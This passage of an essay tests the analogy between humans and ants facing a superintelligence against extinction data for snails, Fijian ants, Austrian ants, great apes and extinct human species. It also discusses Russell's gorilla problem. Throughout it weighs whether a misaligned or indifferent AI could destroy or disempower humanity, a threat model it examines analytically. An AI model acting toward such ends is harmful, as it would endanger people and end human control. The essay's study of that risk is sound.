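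*Resolving the reference class problem at scale* argues that purely statistical methods can reduce the problem for someone who predicts outcomes for many individuals at once, such as an insurer, but can't solve it for a single individual. The arrival of a superintelligence would be a single case. The best available approach is to ask what caused past losses and whether the same cause could apply to humanity. The 94% figure is the most useful one for an amastrid snail because the snail lives on the same small islands as its relatives and faces the same predators, but has little in common with most of the 1.9 million known species.

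### The argument from past relations between species

The essay that sorted relations between agents with conflicting goals into mutualism, avoidance and indifference also argues from a reference class. Its writer expects humans and a misaligned AI to deal with each other as species have in the past. People keep bees because bees pollinate crops, swim away from jellyfish because that is easier than wiping them out, and ignore plankton.

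These examples are mostly large groups of species. Bees, jellyfish and mosquitoes each include thousands of species, and plankton includes drifting life of almost every kind. The writer says that people kill great numbers of mosquitoes without coming near a catastrophe "for mosquitos as a class". This argument has the same weakness as the reply about ants, because a class of thousands of species would almost certainly survive whether people treated each one gently or ruthlessly.

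In another passage, however, the writer counts species, pointing out that humans avoid or ignore vastly more ocean species than the number of mammal species they have ever met. Species are the right unit, and counting them gives the argument its best defence. Of the 163,022 species in the IUCN database that Wiens and Saban used, 989 were extinct, or about 0.6%. Even the random-sample estimate of 7% means that more than nine in ten species have survived humanity so far. An average species has coped fairly well with humans, who are far more powerful and mostly don't care about it.

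The writer also argues that greater power alone shouldn't make destruction more likely, because it makes it easier to avoid a rival or cooperate with it as well as to destroy it. Wiens and Saban's figures give this some support. More genera went extinct in the 1870s, 1890s and 1900s than in any other decades, and the rate has fallen since, although human power has grown enormously.

But the fall may have little to do with how an indifferent agent behaves. Wiens and Saban suggest that conservation has slowed the loss of birds and mammals, so some people cared about them. They also suggest that many of the most vulnerable genera had already gone, leaving hardier ones behind. Neither explanation helps predict how an AI that doesn't care about humans would treat them on first contact. *Extinction accounts* describes one bad first contact, in which the tree snail family Partulidae lost 52% of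 its species within about ten years.

The count also includes a great many species that people have hardly affected. The survival of a deep-sea worm that has never been near a human project is weak evidence about what happens to a species whose home a powerful agent wants. The essay concedes that people have been indifferent to many rainforest species and have harmed them badly, and that an AI with the wrong goal could ruin humanity in the same incidental way. The useful reference class for the anthill warning is therefore species that lived where people wanted to build, farm or introduce new animals, rather than all past relations between species. Those species have suffered far heavier losses than average.

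Even the average isn't very comforting. The risk to humanity could still be 7% even if the essay's writer is right that most species survive a powerful neighbour. That is not far below the more than 10% chance Hubinger gave of AI causing human extinction within a decade.

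## What has happened to ant species with small ranges

Some ant species live on a single island or mountain, so one dam, farm or introduced predator could destroy all their colonies. Of all ants, they are most like the species that matter for the anthill warning, whose homes people wanted for something else. Biologists have reconstructed the history of such ants in unusual detail in Fiji, where about four in five of the species found only there have declined since people arrived. Nobody has shown that people have driven many ant species extinct, but biologists have checked only a small fraction of ant species.

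### How biologists estimate where an ant lives

Kass, Guénard and colleagues (2022), in *The global distribution of known and undiscovered ant biodiversity*, estimated the ranges of nearly all named ant species from records in museums, databases and published papers. Many records gave only a place name, so the researchers worked out the coordinates. After removing errors, they had about 1.48 million records of 14,328 species.

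Their method for drawing each range depended on how many places the species had been found in. For 7,606 species with at least five usable places, they drew an outline around the places and used climate data to estimate which parts of it suited the ant. Another 1,554 species had too few places for the climate model, so they used the outline alone. The remaining 5,168 species, more than a third of the total, had been found in only one or two places, so they drew a circle with a radius of 30 km around each place.

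Such a circle covers about 2,800 square kilometres. Lake Volta in Ghana, the largest reservoir in the world by area, covers about 8,500 square kilometres, so a dam on that scale could flood the whole range of a species that lived only inside the circle. But the 30 km radius allows for imprecise records and isn't based on the ant's biology. A species with one record may live in a single valley or across half a country where nobody else has looked for it.

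To show that an ant species has a small range, biologists have to search the surrounding area and fail to find it there. Islands make this easier because the sea sets a limit. According to *New global map of ant biodiversity*, a release from the Okinawa Institute of Science and Technology, many ants endemic to the Okinawan islands of southern Japan have ranges around 1,000 times smaller than those of species spread across North America and Europe. Their true ranges could be much larger than estimated only if the ants also live somewhere else.

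Kass and colleagues also mapped what they call rarity, which in their usage describes a place and not a species. A place scores highly if many species with small ranges live there. For each square of a world grid, they added up this quantity for every ant species present:

1 / (a + c)

Here a is the area of the species' range and c is a constant, 60,000 square kilometres. A species whose range is a single circle of 30 km radius adds about 17 times as much to the score as one whose range is a million square kilometres. Without the constant it would add about 350 times as much, and the map would mostly show places where a collector had once found an ant that nobody had looked for elsewhere. Kass and colleagues call these places "sampling islands".

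The rarity centres are the highest-scoring tenth of the world's land, excluding Antarctica. They include Madagascar, Sri Lanka, New Guinea and parts of Australia. Only 15% of their area is legally protected, for example as a national park, according to OIST. The most important areas for frogs, reptiles, birds and mammals are only somewhat better protected. Across every group and measure the researchers examined, the protected share ranged from 15% to 29%.

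The researchers then used a computer model to predict how the map would look if biologists had searched everywhere as thoroughly as the best-studied places. About two-thirds of the area now classed as rarity centres kept that status. New centres appeared in the tropical Andes, India's Western Ghats and much of Southeast Asia. On the predicted map, the overlap between ant and vertebrate centres rose from 53% to 78%. Parks created for frogs or birds may therefore protect rare ants too.

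The map can't show which species have disappeared, because many records lack a reliable date and the researchers did not separate old records from new ones. A species last seen in 1900 has a range on the map, just like one collected last year.

### Three thousand years in Fiji

People reached Fiji about 3,000 years ago, but no entomologist published a full account of its ants until 1921. *Genomic signatures indicate biodiversity loss in an endemic island ant fauna* (Liu, Sarnat and colleagues, 2025) uses DNA to study the period before those records. The researchers sequenced museum specimens from recent decades and inferred from their genomes how large each species' population had been in the past.

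The team had more than 4,100 specimens, many in poor condition. Krywko (2025), in *Fiji's ants might be the canary in the coal mine*, explains that some had spent a month in a trap, which broke up their DNA. The researchers cut each ant's DNA at the same recurring points and read only the short stretches next to the cuts, which let them compare the same parts of the genome in thousands of ants. Taxonomists had sorted the ants by appearance into 144 species. The DNA mostly supported this classification, but the team split some species and merged others, which left 127 species.

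Mongabay's *Novel DNA research shows massive native ant decline over hundreds of years* (2026) reports that 88 of these are endemic to Fiji and 16 arrived after European colonisation. The rest are native to the wider Pacific and reached Fiji either naturally or with the first settlers, the Lapita people.

The researchers also found that ants had colonised the islands at least 65 times, starting millions of years ago. If several Fijian species are one another's closest relatives, a single arrival can explain them all, but if a species' closest relatives live overseas, its ancestors probably arrived separately. *Colonize, radiate, decline* (Liu, Sarnat and colleagues, 2020), an earlier study by much of the same team, traced 14 Fijian species of trap-jaw ants to one arrival between 9 and 14 million years ago.

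The same DNA can show whether a population has grown or shrunk. Mutations create new genetic variants, and chance removes some in every generation. A small population loses variants faster, so a species with very little diversity probably descends from a small number of recent ancestors. A shrinking population also tends to lose its rarest variants first, while a fast-growing one accumulates many new variants that only a few individuals carry. Researchers simulate populations with different histories and choose the history whose simulation best matches the variants in real ants.

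The 2020 study used this approach on eight trap-jaw ant species, comparing four possible population histories for each: a constant size, a sudden change, a gradual change, and a sudden fall followed by growth. The populations of two species that also live outside Fiji had grown, one about 10-fold and the other about 22-fold. Those of the six endemic species had shrunk, on average to about a quarter of their former size. The two that live mainly in upland forest had shrunk most, to about 15%.

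In the larger study, Liu and colleagues found that 79% of the 88 endemic species were in decline. The declines began after people arrived and have accelerated in the past 300 years, while the recently arrived species have expanded.

The best predictor of decline among the endemics was sensitivity to habitat disturbance. Beckwith writes in *Revealed*, a summary for the American Association for the Advancement of Science, that most endemic ants live in intact forest at high elevations, while the species that have expanded do best in disturbed lowlands. The few endemics that are stable tend to tolerate towns and farmland.

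Alexander Mikheyev, a senior member of the team, told Krywko that the early declines are not surprising. The first settlers cut and burned forest to make fields, and not all ants that evolved in forest do well in fields. In the nineteenth century, European traders came for sandalwood and brought fire ants.

This is close to the harm that Hawking described. The farmers wanted fields, and the traders wanted sandalwood and probably never noticed the ants on their ships. But the harm took far longer than a flood, and other ants probably caused some of it. Evan Economo, another senior member of the team, says in the University of Maryland's *New Study Shows Island Ant Communities in Sharp Decline* that the spread of non-native ants probably contributed to the endemics' decline. A visitor to a Fijian town could see ants everywhere and not know that most of the country's endemic species were declining.

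### What the Fijian declines do and don't establish

A species that has fallen to a quarter of its former numbers may stay at that level for thousands of years, recover, or die out. The smaller its population and range, the more easily a single fire or newly introduced predator could wipe it out.

The figure of 79% also covers only species that collectors have found recently. An ant that died out in the first century of human settlement left no specimens to sequence, so it counts as neither a decline nor a loss. Very rare ants may be missing too. Fiji has about 187 recognised ant species, according to *Revision and Microtomography of the Pheidole knowlesi Group*, but the genetic study included only 127. In the trap-jaw study, Liu and colleagues left out six rare species for lack of material, and only eight species had enough specimens for an estimate of past population size.

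These methods estimate effective population size, which is roughly the number of breeding individuals. In ants this depends on queens and their mates, so a colony of 200,000 workers with one queen may count for no more than a colony of 200. A fall in effective size therefore does not show how much the total number of ants has fallen.

Recent changes are also hard to detect. A population with effective size N keeps, on average, a fraction (1 − 1/(2N))^t of its genetic diversity after t generations. A population that crashed to 1,000 breeding individuals would still have about 95% of its diversity after 100 generations, whereas one that crashed to 100 would have about 61%. If an ant generation lasts three years, 100 generations is the whole period since Europeans first reached Fiji. The mix of rare and common variants changes sooner than total diversity, which makes recent crashes easier to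 detect, but a severe one in the past few decades could easily be missed.

The dates also depend on the length of a generation, because genetic models measure time in generations and researchers convert the result into years. Red harvester ant colonies in New Mexico usually begin to reproduce at age five, while other species may start much sooner. If the team assumed a generation half the true length, a decline it dated to 3,000 years ago would actually have begun 6,000 years ago, before anyone lived in Fiji.

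Biologists have a natural explanation for such declines. In 1959 and 1961 the biologist E. O. Wilson, who had studied the ants of Fiji and neighbouring islands, proposed a pattern he called the taxon cycle. A species reaches an island and settles in disturbed habitats near the coast. Its descendants gradually move into the forests of the interior and become more specialised and less common. Newcomers from overseas may eventually replace them. In 2020 Liu and colleagues thought their results partly fitted this idea, since the upland species had declined most. One of the six declines was not statistically significant.

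The larger study makes the taxon cycle a less convincing explanation for the whole pattern. The ancestors of Fiji's endemic ants arrived at very different times, some millions of years apart, so a natural cycle should have left some species early in their decline and others late. Instead, about 70 species began to decline within the same 3,000 years. A common cause would explain the timing, and the arrival of people is the obvious candidate. The researchers still cannot say how much of the damage came from farming, trade or introduced ants.

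Some endemic species have also done well, so a small range is not always permanent. In *Genomic and phenomic analysis of island ant community assembly*, Darwell, Fischer and colleagues found that most of Fiji's endemic *Pheidole* ants had declined, but that several were expanding and one had colonised the Cook Islands.

Fiji's ants may be faring worse than average. Cong Liu, who led both genetic studies, notes in OIST's *Island ant communities show signs of ‘insect apocalypse’* that most recorded extinctions have happened on islands, where endemic species often evolve traits that leave them sensitive to change. Economo told the Guardian, as quoted in Smithsonian magazine's *Fiji’s Ants Are Struggling*, that there is "a lot of uncertainty and debate about what is actually happening" to insects worldwide. In October 2026, Edwards, Esquerré and colleagues reported a similar decline in a group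 of Fijian bees in *Genomics Reveal Population Crash and Range Contraction in Elusive Fijian Hylaeus Bees*.

### How many ants are officially threatened

The IUCN's worldwide Red List covers very few ants. AntWiki's *IUCN Red List vulnerable species* has 129 entries, equal to less than 1% of named ant species. "Vulnerable" is the mildest of the list's three categories of threat, below endangered and critically endangered. The IUCN made most of its ant listings in 1996, so they provide little information about what has happened since.

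The 129 entries are far from a random sample. Many are social parasites, ants that live in the nests of other ant species and depend on the host's workers. They are unusually vulnerable because they need both suitable land and a healthy host population. The high share of threatened species among the listed ants therefore can't be generalized to all ants.

Progress since then has been slow. The IUCN's specialist group for ants, which had 14 members in 2023, set out to assess 50 species and reassess another 50 by 2025. By the end of 2023 it had assessed or begun reviewing 29, 21 of them in a single genus. Even at its target rate of 50 new species every five years, the group would need about 1,400 years to assess the 14,000 known species once.

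National lists can be much more thorough. *Rote Liste der Ameisen* (Glaser, Ambach and colleagues, 2024) is the first national assessment of Austria's ants. The country has 146 recorded species, ten of which live only in buildings.

| Status in Austria | Number of species |
|---|---|
| Critically endangered | 15 |
| Endangered | 20 |
| Vulnerable | 28 |
| Near threatened | 41 |
| Least concern | 24 |
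| Too little data | 6 |
| Not evaluated | 12 |

The three threatened categories contain 63 species, almost half of the 128 that the team could classify. No species appears as extinct in Austria.

Each threatened category corresponds to a probability of extinction within the country. A critically endangered species has at least a 50% chance of dying out within ten years or three generations, whichever is longer. An endangered species has at least a 20% chance within twenty years or five generations, and a vulnerable one has at least a 10% chance within a century. If these figures are right, the expected loss over the next century or so is at least 14 of Austria's ant species, about a tenth of the total.

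Glaser and colleagues based the probabilities on habitat rather than observed declines in ant populations. They had 58,548 records, but about 90% of those with a date came from the previous 30 years and fewer than 1% came from before 1900, which left too few older records to measure trends. Instead, they used a map that assigns every 10-metre square of Austria to one of 157 habitat types, and estimated how much of each type a species occupies from how often it appeared in samples there. For example, if an ant appeared in 5 of 100 samples from a type of grassland that covers 1,000 square kilometres, they would estimate that it occupies about 50 square kilometres of that grassland. They then considered whether the species' habitats were growing or shrinking.

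This is a sensible way to find species at risk, but it can't show that a species has already disappeared. An ant that disappeared from Austria in 1800 would probably never have entered the records. The list of living species is still incomplete. Between 2017 and 2022 biologists added three species to the national total, one of which the ant specialist Bernhard Seifert found among specimens already in a collection.

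Most of Austria's ants also live in other countries, so their disappearance from Austria would be a local extinction. But the team judged that the loss of three species there, including *Lasius austriacus*, would severely damage or wipe out their world populations.

### Two ants that almost nobody could find

*Aneuretus simoni*, a small ant from the forests of Sri Lanka, is the only living species of its subfamily, so the subfamily's survival depends on it. Fossils show that its extinct relatives once lived in Europe and North America. The IUCN listed *A. simoni* as critically endangered in 1996.

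Later surveys found the ant in more Sri Lankan forests than biologists had known about. Part of its apparent rarity came from a lack of searching, so a biologist relying on the older records might have exaggerated the danger. Its range is still small, however, and people have cleared much of the island's wet lowland forest. The ant has no population outside Sri Lanka from which it could recover if the forests it lives in disappeared.

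An Australian species, *Nothomyrmecia macrops*, was missing for much longer. Collectors found two workers in Western Australia in 1931, and several expeditions then failed to find any more, but the species was not extinct. In 1977 the entomologist Robert Taylor came across it in South Australia, more than 1,000 km away. It forages on cold nights, when few people look for ants.

### Few extinctions, or extinctions that nobody saw

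The Red List does not appear to list any ant species as extinct. This could mean ants have coped well with people, or that nobody has been able to notice the losses.

There is some reason to think ants have coped well. Many can live in a small patch of surviving forest, and a single fertile queen can found a new population. All 88 endemic species in the Fijian study have survived 3,000 years of farming and about two centuries of global trade. The rediscovery of *Nothomyrmecia* shows that an ant can go unnoticed for decades and still be alive. Francisco Sánchez-Bayo, an ecologist not involved in the Fijian research, told Mongabay that ants are known for their resilience, though he took the study as further evidence that people are harming most insects.

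The lack of recorded extinctions adds little to this case, because the record is so small. If 1% of all ant species, about 140, had died out, a random sample of 150 species would still have about a 22% chance of containing none of them. If 7% had died out, which is the loss researchers estimated for all species from a sample of land snails, such a sample would very probably include at least one extinct ant species. But the specialists who compiled the Red List chose mostly ants they already knew about and believed to be alive, so their selection was poorly suited to finding extinct ones.

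Senckenberg's *Ants Worldwide* cites an international team's estimate that there are two to three times as many ant species as the roughly 14,000 that biologists have described. That would leave 14,000 to 28,000 species undescribed, many of them probably in tropical forests that people are clearing. If 5% of those had died out, 700 to 1,400 ant species would have disappeared before anyone named them.

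Snails also leave better evidence than ants. Their shells can last in the soil for centuries, so biologists can identify an island species that died out before any naturalist arrived, but an ant's body usually decays. This must partly explain why many snail species are recorded as extinct and no ant species are.

The second explanation seems to me more likely to be at least partly right. People have cleared a great deal of tropical forest, many ants live in very small areas, and most of Fiji's endemic ants have declined, so I would be surprised if no ant species had been lost. But the evidence doesn't support a precise number, and so many of Fiji's endemic ants have survived that it would be unwise to assume ants have suffered as badly as island snails.

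Fiji could provide a partial test. The entomologist William Mann published his account of its ants in 1921, and later collectors have searched the islands much more thoroughly. Any species that Mann recorded but nobody can find now may well be extinct. But even a complete comparison would cover only the past century, so it would miss any species that disappeared during the first 2,900 years of human settlement.

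## What the great apes and extinct humans show

Ants make up one family, and humans belong to another, Hominidae, the great apes. It has eight living species: humans, chimpanzees, bonobos, two species of gorilla and three of orangutan. All seven species other than humans are endangered or critically endangered, mainly because of people, so the great apes' record alongside humans is less reassuring than the ants'.

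### The state of the great apes

| Species | Red List status | Estimated number in the wild | Main threats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzee | Endangered | 300,000 to 670,000 | Hunting, loss of forest, disease |
| Bonobo | Endangered | 29,500 to 50,000 | Hunting, loss of forest |
| Western gorilla | Critically endangered | 150,000 or more | Hunting, Ebola |
| Eastern gorilla | Critically endangered | About 8,000 | Hunting, farming, mining, armed conflict |
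| Bornean orangutan | Critically endangered | 104,700 | Logging, fire, oil palm plantations |
| Sumatran orangutan | Critically endangered | 11,694 | Loss of forest, capture for trade |
| Tapanuli orangutan | Critically endangered | 716 | Small farms, logging, landslides, industrial projects |

Several of these numbers are rough. The chimpanzee total is the sum of the figures for four subspecies in *Apes Overview*, a 2020 survey. One of them, the western chimpanzee, could number anywhere from 17,600 to 96,700. The bonobo estimates date from 1997 and 2001, and the 2015 edition of *Apes Overview* notes that researchers had surveyed only 30% of the bonobo's historic range. The western gorilla figure is an estimate from about 2011 for the main subspecies, and later surveys found more gorillas.

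The orangutan counts are newer. Xinhua's *Survey shows Sumatran orangutan population decline amid conservation challenges* (2026) reports the two Sumatran figures, which come from an Indonesian government survey of 2021 to 2023. The Bornean figure comes from the Korean journalist 정's *멸종 위기 '오랑우탄'…다음은 우리일 수 있다* (roughly, "Endangered orangutans: we could be next", 2026).

Sources differ on the eastern gorilla's conservation status. Mongabay's *Ebola, twins and women-led conservation* (2026) calls it endangered, but *Eastern Gorilla*, a page from the United Nations convention on migratory species (CMS), and the IUCN Red List's 2016 assessment, *Gorilla beringei (Eastern Gorilla)*, list it as critically endangered.

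*State of the Apes* explains that a species with hundreds of thousands of members can still be endangered, because a steep decline can qualify it as well as low numbers. A species is endangered if its population falls by more than half within ten years or three generations, whichever is longer, and critically endangered if it falls by more than 80%. The 2016 assessment warned that, if their decline continued, eastern gorillas would fall in number by about 93% between 1994 and 2054, a span of three generations. Newer figures for Grauer's gorilla, the more numerous of the two eastern subspecies, show a similar rate. Its numbers have fallen by about 60% in 20 years, and three such falls in a row would leave 6.4% of the original population.

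These listings mostly describe how fast numbers are falling rather than a calculated chance of extinction, as in the Austrian ant assessment. No great ape species has died out in the past 500 years, so "great apes are still here" is as true as "ants are still here", even though seven of the eight species are seriously threatened.

The Tapanuli orangutan comes closest to Hawking's story, because there is a hydropower project in its range. Biologists thought the species lived only in Batang Toru, a forest in northern Sumatra, until September 2025, when they confirmed a second population about 32 km away, according to Mongabay's *Orangutan Day* (2026). Two months later a cyclone set off tens of thousands of landslides in Batang Toru and killed an estimated 58 of the apes. TerraDaily's *Climate change-fuelled storm decimated world's rarest great ape* puts the loss at about 7% of the species.

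Small-scale farming and logging are a bigger threat to the orangutans than the hydropower plant, and account for about 70% of the direct loss of their forest. Most of the damage comes from many people who each want a little more land, so an engineer could not stop it by moving one project.

### Matching by rank and by age

No rule sets how old or varied a taxonomic family must be, so two families may not be comparable. For much of the twentieth century, many taxonomists put the other great apes in a separate family, Pongidae, and kept Hominidae for humans and their extinct relatives. Later taxonomists merged the two families because chimpanzees are more closely related to humans than to orangutans. Anyone forecasting humanity's future from the living species in its family would have gone from a sample of one thriving species to a sample of eight, seven of them declining, only because the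 classification had changed.

Age is a less arbitrary basis for comparison. *The Antiquity and Evolutionary History of Social Behavior in Bees* estimates that ants originated 115 to 135 million years ago. The orangutan line split from the one leading to gorillas, chimpanzees and humans roughly 15 million years ago, and the last common ancestor of humans and gorillas lived 8 to 10 million years ago. The ant family is therefore about eight times as old as the great ape family.

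A group of human relatives as old as the ants would have to include most mammals. Many estimates place the common ancestor of the placental mammals, which include whales, bats, mice and people, around 80 to 100 million years ago. Adding marsupials such as kangaroos moves the common ancestor back to perhaps 160 million years ago, and ants originated between those two times.

This match gives a much milder forecast. There are about 6,000 living mammal species, nearly all of them placental. The IUCN counts a little over 80 mammal species, or about 1.4%, as extinct since 1500. Of the species it has been able to assess, it classes about a quarter as threatened. Most mammal species have survived the rise of humans, though often with losses, and mammals as a whole are no closer to disappearing than ants are.

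Widening the group slightly to include gibbons, the small apes of Asia, does not improve the outlook. *State of the Apes* recognises 20 gibbon species, and all are threatened too. The outlook improves only when the group includes animals such as rats and bats, which live very differently from apes.

A group's age is also an imperfect guide, because it does not determine how well its members do. *Insights into Ant Phylogeny from Mitogenomic Sampling Across All Extant Subfamilies* notes that ants remained ecologically modest for their first 60 to 80 million years. Either way, a forecaster faces the reference class problem and has to decide which similarities affect survival. Humans resemble chimpanzees in body size and breeding rate but are closer to house mice in numbers and spread.

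### The other human species

The survival record is worst when the group is narrowed to the genus *Homo*. At least four other kinds of human were alive within the past 100,000 years, and all are now extinct.

Neanderthals lived in Europe and western Asia. *A simple analytical model for Neanderthal disappearance due to genetic dilution* dates their origin to around 400,000 years ago and their disappearance to between 41,000 and 39,000 years ago. The Denisovans, whom researchers first identified from DNA in a Siberian cave, lived across parts of Asia, and their youngest known remains are probably between 48,000 and 32,000 years old. *Homo floresiensis*, a very small human from the Indonesian island of Flores, and *Homo luzonensis*, from the Philippines, both disappear from the record around 50,000 years ago. The last known *Homo erectus* lived on Java about 110,000 years ago.

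The dates for the two island species are rough because they come from a few sites. Researchers almost never find a fossil of the last member of a species, so each species probably survived past the date of its youngest known remains.

*Homo sapiens* spread through Eurasia in the same period, so it is an obvious possible cause of the Neanderthals' disappearance. The genetic dilution paper groups the explanations under demography, environment, competition and interbreeding, and more than one may be right.

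If a species lives in small, scattered groups, a few bad years can leave one group with too few young adults, and members of another may have to have children with close relatives. Researchers who favour the demographic explanation think such problems might have wiped out the Neanderthals even if no other humans had arrived.

Climate may have made matters worse for the Neanderthals. *Climate change in Europe between 90 and 50 kyr BP* found that their population fell even though the area of suitable territory stayed stable or grew. The paper suggests that groups became trapped in places that were getting worse, such as southern Europe, and could not reach better land or exchange members with one another. If both happened together, it gives the Neanderthals almost no chance of survival. A species can therefore decline despite having plenty of habitable land if its members can't reach it.

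Researchers also disagree about how long the Neanderthals lasted in Iberia. Some think they disappeared by the end of a severe cold period about 48,000 years ago, or soon after. Others think they survived in refuges until another severe cold period some 8,000 years later. *Pathways at the Iberian crossroads* points out that in both accounts climate was decisive in reducing Neanderthal numbers. It also cautions that a population's stability depends not only on its size but also on its growth rate, its mobility and how many people its culture allows the land to support.

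Competition is the explanation most relevant to AI. According to the paper on Europe's climate, no one has substantiated direct clashes between Neanderthals and *Homo sapiens*, but the mere presence of *Homo sapiens* may have kept Neanderthals out of the best places. The paper cites the biologist Georgy Gause's principle that two species cannot go on living in the same uniform environment if they need exactly the same things. One reply to the anthill warning was that ants persist because their needs barely overlap with ours. Neanderthals hunted the same animals as *Homo sapiens* and sheltered in the same caves. If competition did destroy them, the reply is right about the mechanism, and people's safety from a superintelligence would depend on how many of the things they need it also wanted.

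This evidence does not clearly show that *Homo sapiens* caused the other human species to die out. The timing in Europe is consistent with that explanation, since Neanderthals had survived earlier ice ages but disappeared after modern humans settled there permanently. But *Homo erectus* seems to have disappeared from Java before modern humans reached the island, so at least one human species probably died out for other reasons.

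The count of lost human species is also a poor guide to humanity's odds. Neanderthals probably numbered in the tens of thousands at most, and the two small island species may have been rarer still. We can't infer from their extinction how a species of eight billion would fare, though it does show that intelligence, fire and tools don't guarantee a human species' survival.

### Whether a species can survive through interbreeding

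Neanderthals did not vanish completely. People of non-African ancestry get about 2% of their DNA from them, and some populations in Asia and Oceania also carry Denisovan DNA. In the online exchange about Grace's essay, the commenter who defended ants' prospects also used this fact to defend people's prospects. The commenter wrote that polar bears may disappear, but they can breed with other bears, so in a sense they will not be entirely gone. The commenter thought many recorded extinctions might be of this kind, which would make them different from the loss of all humans to AI.

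Interbreeding can end a population without killing anyone. Suppose that in each generation a fraction m of the parents in a group are newcomers, and that everyone mixes freely. After t generations, the original population's share of the group's ancestry is (1 − m)^t. If m is 1%, the share falls to about 5% after 300 generations, or roughly 7,500 years. In a group of 1,000 people, that takes ten newcomers per generation. The genetic dilution paper applies the same idea to repeated small migrations of modern humans into Neanderthal territory. But geneticists have found no clear sign of recent *Homo sapiens* ancestry in the few late Neanderthals whose DNA they have read, which makes it harder to believe that dilution alone explains the Neanderthals' disappearance.

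If Neanderthals and modern humans interbred freely, some biologists would count them as one species. The end of the Neanderthals would then be the loss of a regional branch of that species, like the loss of the West African black rhino, and the list of extinct human species would be shorter. It would probably still include the small humans of Flores and Luzon.

The original argument can't apply to AI, because people and machines can't have children together. The commenter compared the loss of polar bears to AI killing all white, blue-eyed people, which would not be human extinction. Other people survive in that example, but if an AI killed everyone, no related population would be left to carry human genes forward.

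The nearest equivalent to interbreeding would be cultural. Developers train AI systems on human writing, so a machine that outlived humanity might preserve human languages, jokes and mathematics. Someone who cares mainly about ideas might take some comfort from that. But Neanderthals who had children with modern humans left biological descendants, and preserving human culture would not do that. People might gradually change themselves with machines, through implants for example, and their descendants could then be a mixture of both. That would be closer to interbreeding, but it would require people and machines to live together for a long time, and the warning is that this may not happen.

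### The gorilla problem

In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell, co-author of a standard AI textbook, compares humans to gorillas rather than ants. He calls this the gorilla problem. The ancestors of gorillas also gave rise to the human line, and gorillas now have little say in what happens to them. Russell asks whether people could keep control of their own future in a world with machines much more intelligent than they are. Shah retells the problem in *Can We Really Control AI?* and stresses how much gorillas' existence depends on human will.

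Russell compares species with species, which avoids the confusion over units. His comparison also supports a weaker prediction than the anthill analogy, in which the flooded ants die. Gorillas are still alive, but they have lost control over whether they stay alive.

The two subspecies of eastern gorilla have fared differently, and their own abilities explain little of the difference. Mountain gorillas fell below 620 in the 1980s and now number more than 1,000, according to Senckenberg's *IUCN Green Status Assessment reveals uneven recovery for Eastern Gorillas* (2026), because governments guarded their parks and vets treated sick animals. Berggorilla & Regenwald Direkthilfe's *Gorillas on the IUCN Red List of Threatened Species* records that the subspecies has moved from critically endangered to endangered. Grauer's gorillas, which live in a part of the Congo with mines and armed groups,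 have fallen below 7,000, though some populations have held steady in forests that local communities manage.

Mountain gorillas have made gains because a more powerful species decided to save them. Senckenberg warns that these gains could quickly reverse if protection stopped, and a misaligned AI might have no interest in protecting humans. If an AI were merely indifferent, the better comparison would be with gorillas before anyone protected them. They survived for thousands of years in forests that people had little use for, and declined when people wanted the land and the meat.

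### Slow breeding, small ranges and hunting

Apes breed slowly, live in small areas and suffer from hunting. Each of these is a reason to doubt that they are a good model for humanity, though slow breeding is a weaker reason than it seems.

GRASP and IUCN's *GRASP & IUCN Great Apes Status Report 2018* says great apes breed too slowly for their populations to cope with heavy, continued losses, and orangutan mothers wait seven to nine years between births. Humans are not so different. Mountain gorillas increased from 620 to 1,000 over about 40 years, which is growth of 1.2% a year. The human population grew at about 1.4% a year when it doubled from four billion in the mid-1970s to eight billion in 2022. Some countries have grown by over 3% a year, but fire ants recover from disaster far faster than humans or great apes.

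Hunting is a better reason for doubt. The same status report lists poaching, especially for meat, as the most significant threat to most great apes. Poaching is deliberate, so these deaths add little to a warning about unintended harm, and an AI would have no obvious reason to hunt people for food.

Orangutans provide better evidence, because people have harmed them largely by taking their forest. Borneo lost more than 100,000 orangutans between 1999 and 2015, about as many as live there now. Hunters killed some of them, but the main causes were logging, fire and clearance for oil palm, according to the Korean report. Most of the people who bought the timber and palm oil had nothing against orangutans and had probably never thought about them.

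The point about small areas holds for the Tapanuli orangutan but less well for the chimpanzee, which lives in 21 African countries but is still endangered. Its eastern subspecies alone has a range of about 1.1 million square kilometres, nearly 400 times the area of the circle that Kass and colleagues drew around an ant known from a single place. But that range is less than 1% of the world's land, and almost all of it is tropical forest or wooded savannah. Humans are the only living apes to have settled in deserts, on the Arctic coast and on remote islands, so the decline of the other apes can't show how much harder humans would be to wipe out.

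## Whether humanity's numbers and worldwide spread protect it

Biologists have compared thousands of species to learn why some are much more likely to die out than others. The best protection they have found is a large range, followed by the ability to live in many kinds of habitat. Humans have both, but a large range doesn't protect a species from a threat that covers all of it, so people could still die out if an AI made the whole planet unlivable.

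### Which traits predict extinction

In *Global patterns and drivers of extinction risk in island endemic terrestrial vertebrates*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared 31,865 species of birds, mammals, reptiles and amphibians. About a quarter live only on islands. Since 1500, 3.12% of those island species have died out, compared with 0.30% of the rest, so the island species account for about three-quarters of the extinctions. In every group except amphibians, the species at lowest risk were those that live on both islands and continents, as humans do.

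Island species also face other dangers, such as introduced rats and cats, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of range. The researchers used statistical models that included many traits together. Among island species, a small range and a narrow choice of habitats were the most reliable predictors of a high threat level. The result for range could have been circular, because the Red List sometimes classes a species as threatened partly because its range is small. But when the researchers excluded species listed on those grounds, range still predicted risk, as did habitat breadth, though the evidence for habitat breadth was weak in mammals.

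Larger island animals were also at greater risk. On a scale from 0 (least concern) to 5 (extinct), the estimated effect of body size was 0.43 for mammals, 0.27 for reptiles and 0.24 for birds, with no clear effect for amphibians. Large animals tend to breed slowly, need more land and attract hunters. Among island mammals, species higher in the food chain were at greater risk.

The effect of body size is less consistent in other studies. *Which traits predispose species to extinction?*, a review of 559 statistical models from 122 publications, found that species with larger ranges and broader habitats were always at lower risk, but body size had no consistent effect. In *Assessing patterns of extinction risk amongst mammal species in Nigeria*, heavier mammals were at lower risk, while those with larger brains and longer generations were at higher risk.

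Zhang and colleagues had too little data to test generation length, but *Ecological traits predict extinction risk of the world's traded carnivores* estimates its link to extinction risk in carnivores. An increase of one standard deviation (a measure of how much a trait varies between species) in generation length multiplied the odds that a carnivore was threatened by 2.56, which would raise a 50% chance to 72%. An increase of one standard deviation in habitat breadth would lower a 50% chance to 29%.

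Dispersal distance, roughly how far animals move from where they were born, had the largest effect and would raise the chance to 84%, probably because carnivores that travel far need a lot of land. This is surprising, since an animal that travels far should find it easier to escape local trouble.

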